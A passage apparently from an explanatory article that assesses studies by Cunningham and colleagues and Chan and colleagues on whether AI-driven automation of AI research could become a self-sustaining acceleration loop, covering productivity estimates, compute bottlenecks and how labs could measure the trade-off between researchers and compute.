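The fourfold gain is probably too high. Engineers estimated it themselves, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even if engineers were four times as productive at their own tasks, total research would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs compute. With these corrections, the loop falls short even if algorithms improve tenfold a year. Research input may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

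But the average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and don't rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining soon. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so their conclusion isn't independent evidence.

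An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose running a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind because AI is better at problems where it can easily check the answer. For the same reason, AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy.

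AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expect little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, compute and labour are complements, and a fixed stock of chips would hold back even a very large number of automated researchers.
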